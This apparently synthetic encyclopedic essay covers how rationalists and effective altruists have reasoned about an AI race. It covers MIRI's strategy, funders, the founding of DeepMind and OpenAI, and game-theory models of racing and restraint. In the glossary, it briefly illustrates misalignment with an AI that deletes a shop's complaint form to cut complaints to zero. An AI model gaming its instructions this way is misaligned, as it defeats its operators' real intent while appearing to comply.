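# How rationalists and effective altruists have reasoned about racing to build advanced AI

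## The two communities and the choice they faced

Rationalism and effective altruism are overlapping movements whose members have argued about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) for most of the past twenty years. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, and effective altruists, or EAs, try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many people in both movements came to think that an AI system far more intelligent than any human could wipe out humanity, at a time when most scientists in the field ignored the idea. Some of them then founded, funded or joined the companies that now compete to build such systems.

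The EA Forum's *AI race*, an entry in the effective altruists' online reference guide, defines an AI race as a competition between rival teams to be the first to develop advanced AI. Anyone who fears the technology faces an awkward choice about whether to join, because staying out does not stop the others. Members of the two movements have reached opposite conclusions, often while agreeing about the danger.

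### Rationalism

The rationalist community grew up around a few blogs, and its main meeting place is LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. It is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz. LessWrong's welcome page defines being more rational as being more likely to reason your way to accurate beliefs, and so to decisions that advance your goals. In practice this means holding beliefs as probabilities and using Bayes' theorem to adjust them as evidence comes in. For example, someone who hears a smoke alarm should think a fire is more likely than before, but by a smaller amount if that alarm often goes off for burnt toast.

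The habit matters for AI because a person who thinks this way treats even a 10% chance that everyone dies as an emergency. The people who run LessWrong say they do it mainly because they want powerful AI to turn out well. They trace the site's interest in AI to Yudkowsky, who was writing about it before the forum existed, and to members who wanted to improve the world and decided many years ago that AI would greatly affect its future.

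In 2000, Yudkowsky founded an earlier institution, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up AI development. He then became worried about the dangers of AI, and the nonprofit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked for well over a decade on how to make a superintelligent machine safe. In January 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction (Bourgon, 2024). MIRI would keep doing some research, but it would now also press governments for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI has since written in its newsletters of an urgent need to shut down frontier AI development.

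### Effective altruism

Effective altruism began with charity. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer by the news agency AFP, traces it to an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Singer said that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in front of you, you also ought to give up comforts to save a child in another country, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two finance workers, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs to start GiveWell, which measures how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away at least 10% of their income.

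Effective altruists then turned to careers. The organisation 80,000 Hours, named after the rough length of a working life, advises people on which jobs do the most good. Its advisers ask about *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. A doctor adds very little by taking a hospital post that an equally good doctor would otherwise have filled, however many patients she treats. This advice reaches people with most of their careers ahead of them. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) cite a 2024 survey that put the average age in the movement at 32.4.

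MacAskill and others later extended Singer's point from distance to time. If a stranger on another continent counts as much as a neighbour, a person born two centuries from now should count too, which makes preventing human extinction look more important than almost anything else. This view, called longtermism, did not displace the movement's older causes. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports the movement, told AFP that its three big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and called the last "the most controversial one". Many effective altruists work on malaria or chicken welfare and have no particular stake in AI.

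Most of the large-scale money has come through Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all their causes and had funded work on AI safety since 2015. The other donor often mentioned is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists him beside Moskovitz as a funder of research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

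Coefficient Giving's staff compare causes on three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much progress more money could buy. They think AI safety is well suited to donors. A company that makes its AI more powerful benefits immediately, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people, so competing companies will spend too little on safety.

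A simple calculation draws effective altruists to the subject. About eight billion people are alive, so an action that lowered the chance of human extinction by one hundredth of one percentage point would save, on average, 800,000 of them (8,000,000,000 × 0.0001), not counting people not yet born. If the reduction is real, very few other donations or careers can do as much good. But nobody can observe the reduction. Coefficient Giving concedes that, in the similar case of lowering the probability of a bioterror catastrophe, formal cost-effectiveness analysis is not much help with individual grants, and its staff rely on intermediate goals and judgement. Likewise, a person who says that her job at an AI company makes extinction slightly less likely may be right, but she cannot confirm it by measurement.

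### Overlap and disagreement

The two movements share many members and a habit of reasoning in probabilities. According to The Standard, they also share a conviction that preventing human extinction should be a top priority. The EA Forum is the effective altruists' counterpart to LessWrong, and many writers post the same essays on both. Still, some members of each movement don't consider themselves part of the other.

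Neither group has an agreed position on AI. When Bourgon's announcement appeared on the EA Forum, one reader congratulated him and wrote that capability work had to slow down if alignment work could not speed up. Another predicted that MIRI would fail at politics and only discourage people from doing useful technical research. The posts that the EA Forum lists under "AI race" include "An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing", from July 2024, and "A frontier AI company should shut down", from June 2026.

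In an informal poll of 39 people on the same forum, 13% wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold arrived. Another 31% preferred other regulation, 5% were neutral, and 5% wanted to speed up development in a safe American lab. Thirty-nine volunteers can't represent a whole movement, and a critic on the forum made the stronger objection that none of them represented the big funders or organisations, which have the money and influence. Still, the range of answers makes it hard to claim that effective altruists as a body want either to race or to stop.

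### Four terms

*Capability work* is research or engineering that makes AI systems able to do more, such as complete a tax return correctly. A clear example is pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan 2026), a hostile history of the rationalists, calls pretraining "the engine-room work".

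*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a shop tells an AI system to reduce the number of customer complaints, and the system removes the complaint form from the website. Complaints fall to zero, so the system has followed the instruction, but not in the way the shop intended. Making the system more capable would not fix this, because it might find a cleverer way to do the wrong thing.

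A *frontier company* trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI is one, but a bank that pays to use OpenAI's model to answer customers' questions is not, even if it relies heavily on AI.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of some other loss from which humanity could never recover. A flood that destroys a town is a catastrophe but not an existential one, because people elsewhere survive and can help to rebuild.

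### The companies

Three frontier companies matter most to this history, and each has some tie to the two communities.

- DeepMind, 2010. Demis Hassabis co-founded it in London, as Stanford HAI's *Demis Hassabis* records. He met an early backer, the investor Peter Thiel, at Yudkowsky's annual conference, according to LittleSis, a public database of connections among powerful people, and Tallinn's fund invested later.
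- OpenAI, 2015. Elon Musk, who for years had spoken publicly about AI as a threat to humanity, helped to create it as a guard against that threat.
- Anthropic, 2021. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to start a company with a focus on safety, as The Indian Express' *Who are the architects of AI* recounts. Daniela is married to Karnofsky of GiveWell, and an early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's best-known donor and now in prison for fraud.

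Some of these ties are weak. Jaan Tallinn objected to a claim on LessWrong that he and Peter Thiel had funded DeepMind, pointing out that his fund missed the first round of investment and ended up with about 1% of the company. Dario Amodei says that he is not part of effective altruism. The tie through staff is broader. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists have gone to work at all three companies because they believe AI could do enormous good but could also destroy humanity unless somebody finds a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values.

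In 2010 it looked as if DeepMind might take decades to reach its goal or never reach it, and the website Neuron Makers describes the company as close to unfundable by the usual standards of venture capital. In September 2026 Coxon wrote on leaving Anthropic that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of a slowdown.

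### Join, influence, slow or refuse

Some people believe both that advanced AI may kill everyone and that others will build it whatever they do. If they didn't think it was dangerous, whether to work on it would be an ordinary career decision, and if they didn't think others would build it, they could prevent the danger by not building it themselves. Someone who holds both beliefs has four options.

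She can join a frontier company, or start one, and try to make the technology safer from the inside. Her case for doing so holds only if her counterfactual impact on how safe the systems are is greater than her impact on how soon they arrive. This is harder to judge if she works on capabilities, and harder still if someone equally careful would otherwise have taken the job.

She can stay outside the companies and try to influence them. She might pay for safety research, as Moskovitz and Tallinn do, or publish advice, as Karnofsky did in February 2023 with "What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century". This doesn't directly speed up AI development, but it depends on people inside the companies listening to her when she has no say in their decisions.

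She can try to slow the technology down, for everyone if possible. The most ambitious version is MIRI's proposed international halt, and a smaller one would be a law that bound every company in one country. For this to work, the slowdown has to apply to the rivals she worries about, and somebody has to use the extra time well.

Or she can refuse to take part, as Coxon did when he resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". She may refuse whatever the effect, because she is unwilling to help build something that could kill everyone, even if someone else would replace her the next day. She may also hope that refusing publicly will influence other people, in which case the effects do matter. AFP reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 100 million views.

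People combine these options and move between them. Coxon did three years of capability work before he quit. Amodei runs a frontier company and has argued for a slowdown. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and also funds research into whether systems like DeepMind's could threaten humanity.

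## What makes AI development a race

Each of the four options depends on how rival developers will respond. *Racing dynamics* are the pressure on those developers to move faster and take less care because someone else may build advanced AI first. This pressure arises only when finishing first brings a large reward and taking less care saves time.

Several researchers have used game theory to work out how strong this pressure is. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. If everyone at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down can't see, so everyone keeps standing, even though they would see just as well if they all sat.

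### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, built a model that later researchers still start from. It works as follows:

- There are n teams, all trying to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
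- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, for enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

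Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, capabilities vary by up to ten points, and a team that abandons every precaution gains one point. If μ is 0.5, the same team beats any fully careful rival.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because AI researchers knew their own staff and funding but not how hard the problem was. The teams are then all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning.

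Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth se to it, because it expects s from its own victory and only s(1 − e) from the rival's. Its expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

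se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, cutting corners never pays and every team chooses s = 1.

If μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, then with two teams en is 2, so both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is 0%. With five teams, en is 5, so s falls to 0.4 and the risk is 60%. Each of the five then has an expected payoff of 0.08, compared with 0.2 if all of them took full precautions. Halving the enmity to 0.5 with five teams raises s to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20%.

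### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. A weak team wins only if every other team is weaker still, so it gives up little by making its rare victories dangerous. When μ is at least en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ). For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, that is 4/12, or 33%. For smaller μ, the chance is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

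If every team knows every capability, only the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team has to set its own safety level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, at which the second team gains nothing by overtaking. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is less than e. When μ is larger, the risk is higher than that formula gives by (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). In the two-team example, the average risk is 42%.

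The formulas give these risks of disaster for μ = 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually adds risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak than the more capable of two.

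Armstrong and colleagues recommended steering research toward methods that reward risk-taking less, building trust between teams and encouraging teams to merge. They also found that secrecy lowers the risk in their model, but this is harder to act on because rivals who hide their progress find it hard to trust each other or reach an agreement. The EA Forum's guide adds that publicising the finding might push teams toward secrecy.

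The model gives every team the same level of enmity, e, so it can't show what happens when an unusually careful team joins. Its results are also very sensitive to e. With two teams and full information, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 reduces the risk of disaster from 42% to about 5%. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe success. If the disaster is human extinction, most people would strongly prefer the rival's success, which means their e is close to 0.

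### Testing the assumptions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first team to finish wins the whole prize. Real AI companies sell less advanced systems along the way, so a company can earn money in second place and has reason to stay near the front for years. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modeled races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

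The score c − s also implies that more care always means less speed. Early readers of the 2013 report objected that car makers fit air bags because customers want them, and that a company with a reputation for accidents loses business. Others replied that a company can protect its reputation by covering up accidents, as Soviet officials tried to do after Chernobyl. Concern for reputation probably discourages companies from selling faulty products, but it is little help if the first serious accident kills everyone.

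A team's safety work may also protect its rivals, which the 2013 model rules out. Katja Grace built a simple model in which it does in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an essay arguing that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it too readily. In her example, a rival puts everything into speed, and unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival would also handle success slightly worse. A player who puts everything into safety goes from a 50% chance of winning to none, but this is still the player's best choice because half of its safety work carries over to the rival. The conclusion depends on the share that carries over, which Grace made up, and on the rival using the work. She says that her models "probably aren't very good", though better than the intuition that one must race.

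Every team in the 2013 model also knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. A real company might let its researchers work without safeguards, tell them that a separate team is managing the risk, and sincerely believe it. It would then take a risk it would have refused had it understood it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a developer who wrongly thinks it is behind may also start cutting corners, and that accurate information would prevent this. They conclude that revealing capabilities can reduce competition if rivals discover they are far apart, but increase it if they discover they are close. This is more believable than the 2013 result that ignorance is always safest. The 2013 teams also choose their safety level only once, whereas a real company can decide to be more careful if its leaders realise that their next system is dangerous.

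Finally, the teams can't make deals, although Armstrong and colleagues say that agreements might keep them out of the worst races. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied a deal in which the weaker competitor gives up one dangerous technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. Some of these deals need no outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping them. But when being ahead is worth a lot, the deals prevent a race only if the gap between the competitors falls within a certain range. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that if competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

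### Three sets of payoffs

The 2013 model leaves out the option of not building AI, which is the option that matters most to people who fear it. In the model, one team always wins the race, and the teams choose only how carefully to build. Grace compares three games in which two players, A and B, can each build or hold back. Building subtracts one unit from a player's payoff. In each table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

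In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. A should therefore build either way, and so should B. They both end up at −1, when they could have had 0 by both holding back.

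Now suppose that building AI destroys everything. Both players lose ten units if either of them builds, and a player who builds still loses one more unit.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| A builds | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

In this kind of race, even the winner loses. Each side does better by holding back whatever the other does, so one side's building gives the other no reason to build. Both sides would stop without a treaty if they understood what winning would bring.

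In Grace's third game, if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and a 50% chance that the ordinary arms race applies, so the payoffs are averages of those in the first two tables.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A should now copy B. If B holds back, A loses 1 unit on average by building. If B builds, A loses 6 by building and 10 by holding back. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both wait for it, while either can catch a rabbit alone. There are two equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which they both hold back, but each has to be confident that the other will hold back too.

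Which game the players are in depends on p, the probability of destruction. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which drops below zero once p passes 45%. When the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10p, which drops below −10 once p passes 90%. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and a stag hunt from 45% to 90%, and above 90% neither player should build. These percentages don't apply to real AI, because Grace invented the payoffs, and she notes that the loss from human extinction is far more than ten times the cost of building AI.

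Vaughn Papenhausen (2026), in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced particular numbers with variables. Suppose that winning has value W, losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom has value −D. Building alone stops being worthwhile when the probability of doom reaches W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%, and Papenhausen notes that some heads of AI companies have publicly given probabilities at least that high. One reader objected that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, since the winner could control the resources of the universe or avoid dying of old age. If W and D are equal, the threshold rises to 50%, so people who agree about the probability of doom can still disagree about which game they are in.

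All of this is consistent with companies going as fast as they can. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. She imagines several cities, each rushing to bring a wooden horse inside its gates before its enemies get one, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' haste doesn't show that a horse is worth having. This distinction matters when a company uses the race to justify endangering other people, because that justification requires the payoffs to be those of a race, as well as rivals who act as if they are in one.

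### When restraint can last

Later models produce the same pattern in more realistic settings. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race or pause. Most of the authors are at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The model assumes that racing to victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, it allows a catastrophe to be many times worse than a safe victory is good.

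Under their formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest will both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. They call this "Preemption". When the ratio is between 1.6 and about 8.9, which they call "Trust", a joint pause is stable, but so is a joint race. Above 8.9, in "Safe Harmony", each state pauses even if the other doesn't.

Their fourth case, "Subversion", arises when one state is ahead. For example, if its lead is slightly larger than the advantage a state gets from cutting corners, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader prefers to pause and the other state prefers to race. Neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt describes this, because the two sides want different things.

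Roussel and colleagues may make a pause look better than it is. In their formulas, when both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence that is certain to be safe. Their "moratorium" is therefore a contest in which both states take perfect care. A pause that ended with the safety problem unsolved, or with nothing built, would be worth less, and the thresholds would be higher.

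*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler calculation. Two developers who are always safe get 59 points each. One who is always unsafe gets 121.6 against a safe rival, unless a disaster wipes out the score. Against a safe rival, being unsafe therefore gives the higher expected score until the chance of disaster reaches 51.5% (1 − 59/121.6). Against an unsafe rival, the threshold is 92.1%, because a safe developer then gets only 5.4 points. Both thresholds are high partly because a disaster harms only the unsafe developer, whereas the disasters that Grace and Roussel and colleagues have in mind would harm everyone.

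In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with no finish line. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can race forever, or they can *pace* by letting capability grow only as fast as safety.

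Fudenberg and Koh compare a measure of the disaster risk that racing brings with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

| | What rises | Racing only, below | Restraint only, above |
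|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Chance of doom | 45% | 90% |
| Papenhausen, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good | Chance of doom | 10% | No such range (only at exactly 100%) |
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | 51.5% | 92.1% |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | Cost of catastrophe relative to a safe win | 1.6 | 8.9 |
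| Fudenberg and Koh, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½ | Disaster risk from racing, as a rate | 0.5 | 1.0 |

This table doesn't show where the real world falls, since every number depends on payoffs that the modelers chose. But five different models all have a wide middle range in which both racing and restraint can last. Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion about competition between states to build superintelligence, which they call a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts instead from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that the two end up sabotaging each other.

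In the middle range, a company can't bring about restraint just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a risk of 0.9, where both companies would prefer to pace. A leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profits if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make a profit-maximising company race. The company would slow down if it expected its rival to stop after catching up.

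Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that fear of disaster can help once a race is under way. If a catastrophe would hit both sides equally, and a rival will deploy its AI anyway, the harm is the same whether a side races or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. Similarly, in Grace's third table, when B builds, A faces a 50% chance of doom whether it builds or not. Making doom a hundred times worse would lower both of A's payoffs by the same amount, so A would still build.

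Tan contrasts this with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. In it, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible, because the report's players haven't yet started racing, while Tan takes the rival's acceleration for granted. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. If the rival might respond to restraint, or if a delay gives safety researchers time to make progress, the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison between racing and waiting. Tan's remedies include sharing the winner's prize, so that coming second is less bad.

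Whether a rival responds depends on what it can see, and Fudenberg and Koh's result on this is close to the opposite of the one from 2013. They assume that companies see each other's models only when the models go on sale, after a delay of L. A company that secretly races for that long gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. If the risk is low, the companies race however short the delay is, and if it is high enough, they can pace however long the delay is. In between, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. The teams in the 2013 model learn about each other and then make a single choice, so information can only change how hard they race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can watch each other and retaliate, so a company has less to gain from speeding up if its rivals will quickly notice.

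## Whether warnings about AI helped to start the race

The models of racing begin with teams that already want to build AI. Some people who fear the technology suspect that their own warnings created some of those teams. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, told an interviewer that the scientist Michael Nielsen thought effective altruists' worries about AI had helped to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and had sped up progress overall. Berger didn't endorse the claim, but he said he hadn't seen the movement give it much attention.

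Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known version of the claim on 3 February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In the text reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us" interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when few people took AGI seriously, and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. By then Yudkowsky had lost nearly all hope that humanity would survive AGI, and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) raises the possibility that Altman was trolling him. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, takes the remark at face value.

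Whether or not Altman was joking, other evidence can support or undermine his claims about history. For the warnings to have sped up the race, they must have changed what somebody did, and that change must have brought advanced AI closer than it would otherwise have been. Evidence of changed behaviour is much easier to find than evidence of changed timing.

### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the 2013 racing model, had already described how a warning can backfire. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is an obvious example. A general idea can also be hazardous, because a capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb can work out many of the details.

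An *attention hazard* arises when drawing attention to an idea increases the risk even though the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has too many possible methods to investigate them all, so a government that constantly talks about defending against viruses may lead an attacker to conclude that viruses work better than explosives.

Warnings about AI are mostly attention hazards. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good was already writing about machines more intelligent than people, so nobody in 2010 could have kept the idea secret. But a writer who warns that the first superintelligent machine could decide humanity's future also tells ambitious people how much they might gain by building it. Unlike Bostrom's attacker, who intends harm, the founders of the AI companies could hear this warning, sincerely want to prevent the harm, and decide that the best way was to build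 the machine themselves.

Bostrom granted that studying existential risk could do more harm than good. He wrote that "one likes to believe" it helps on balance, but he didn't try to weigh the harms against the benefits. He also pointed out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often make people more curious about it, so the people worried about AI should not necessarily have kept quiet.

### DeepMind's first backers

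Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, founded to speed up AI, came to hope that it could build a safe superintelligence before anyone else built an unsafe one. *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode, traces the movement back further, to the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists in the 1980s. The people who first feared AI had therefore often started out excited by it. OpenAI's founders later had a similar plan, but they may not have got it from Yudkowsky, since anyone who thinks a dangerous technology is inevitable may decide to build it first.

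The evidence for a link to DeepMind is more specific. According to LittleSis, Thiel was paying for the conference where Hassabis was one of Yudkowsky's guests. So Thiel was already interested in the subject, and Yudkowsky's part was to bring him and Hassabis together. It is harder to say how much Yudkowsky's ideas influenced Thiel's decision to invest.

*Book review*, a LessWrong post about the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, gives another reason for the investment. Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in AI. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind ran short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014.

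This suggests the connection mattered most at the beginning. Few ordinary investors wanted to fund DeepMind in 2010, so one sympathetic billionaire could make a large difference. If Thiel had refused, Hassabis might have found the money two or three years later, or gone to work on AI at Google. That would have delayed DeepMind, but not necessarily the whole field by as long.

### Musk, Altman and the founding of OpenAI

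Elon Musk seems to have become interested in AI in 2013, when he invested $5 million in DeepMind (Greenspun, 2023, *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*). The following year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He then told a symposium at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. The book can't have sparked his interest in AI, since he had invested in DeepMind before it came out, but it may well have made him more afraid.

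Altman praised *Superintelligence* on his blog in February 2015. On 25 May he emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied "Agree on all" when Altman proposed, a month later, to make safety "a first-class requirement" and put five people in charge, including the two of them and Dustin Moskovitz.

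These emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, are better evidence than Altman's tweet because he wrote them before OpenAI existed, when nobody was arguing over who deserved credit or blame for it. They show that he thought AI might be dangerous, that nobody could stop it, and that Google shouldn't get it first. But Altman knew that Musk, to whom he was writing, worried about AI, so he had a reason to emphasise safety. The warnings probably encouraged his belief that AI might be dangerous, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom had not told anyone to start a rival to Google.

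DeepMind, which Google owned by then, was a large part of Musk's motivation. In February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". So if Yudkowsky's conference helped DeepMind get started, it also indirectly helped to create the rival that Musk wanted.

OpenAI and DeepMind were competing before OpenAI was announced. On 11 December 2015, hours before the announcement, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff enormous counteroffers. The day after the announcement, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

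*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a blog post, argued that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which adding a team usually increases risk. But the model doesn't cover the arrival of an unusually careful team, which is what OpenAI's founders hoped it would be.

### The argument over openness

OpenAI at first promised to make its work available to everyone. When Altman was asked what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used it, he said that many AIs in the hands of mostly good people would keep the occasional bad actor in check.

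Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, objected within a week in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), arguing that the founders were worrying about the wrong person. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who would test an AI until he was confident it was safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wanted to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. If the best researchers all join Dr. Good, he may get far enough ahead to test his AI properly. But if he publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the tests.

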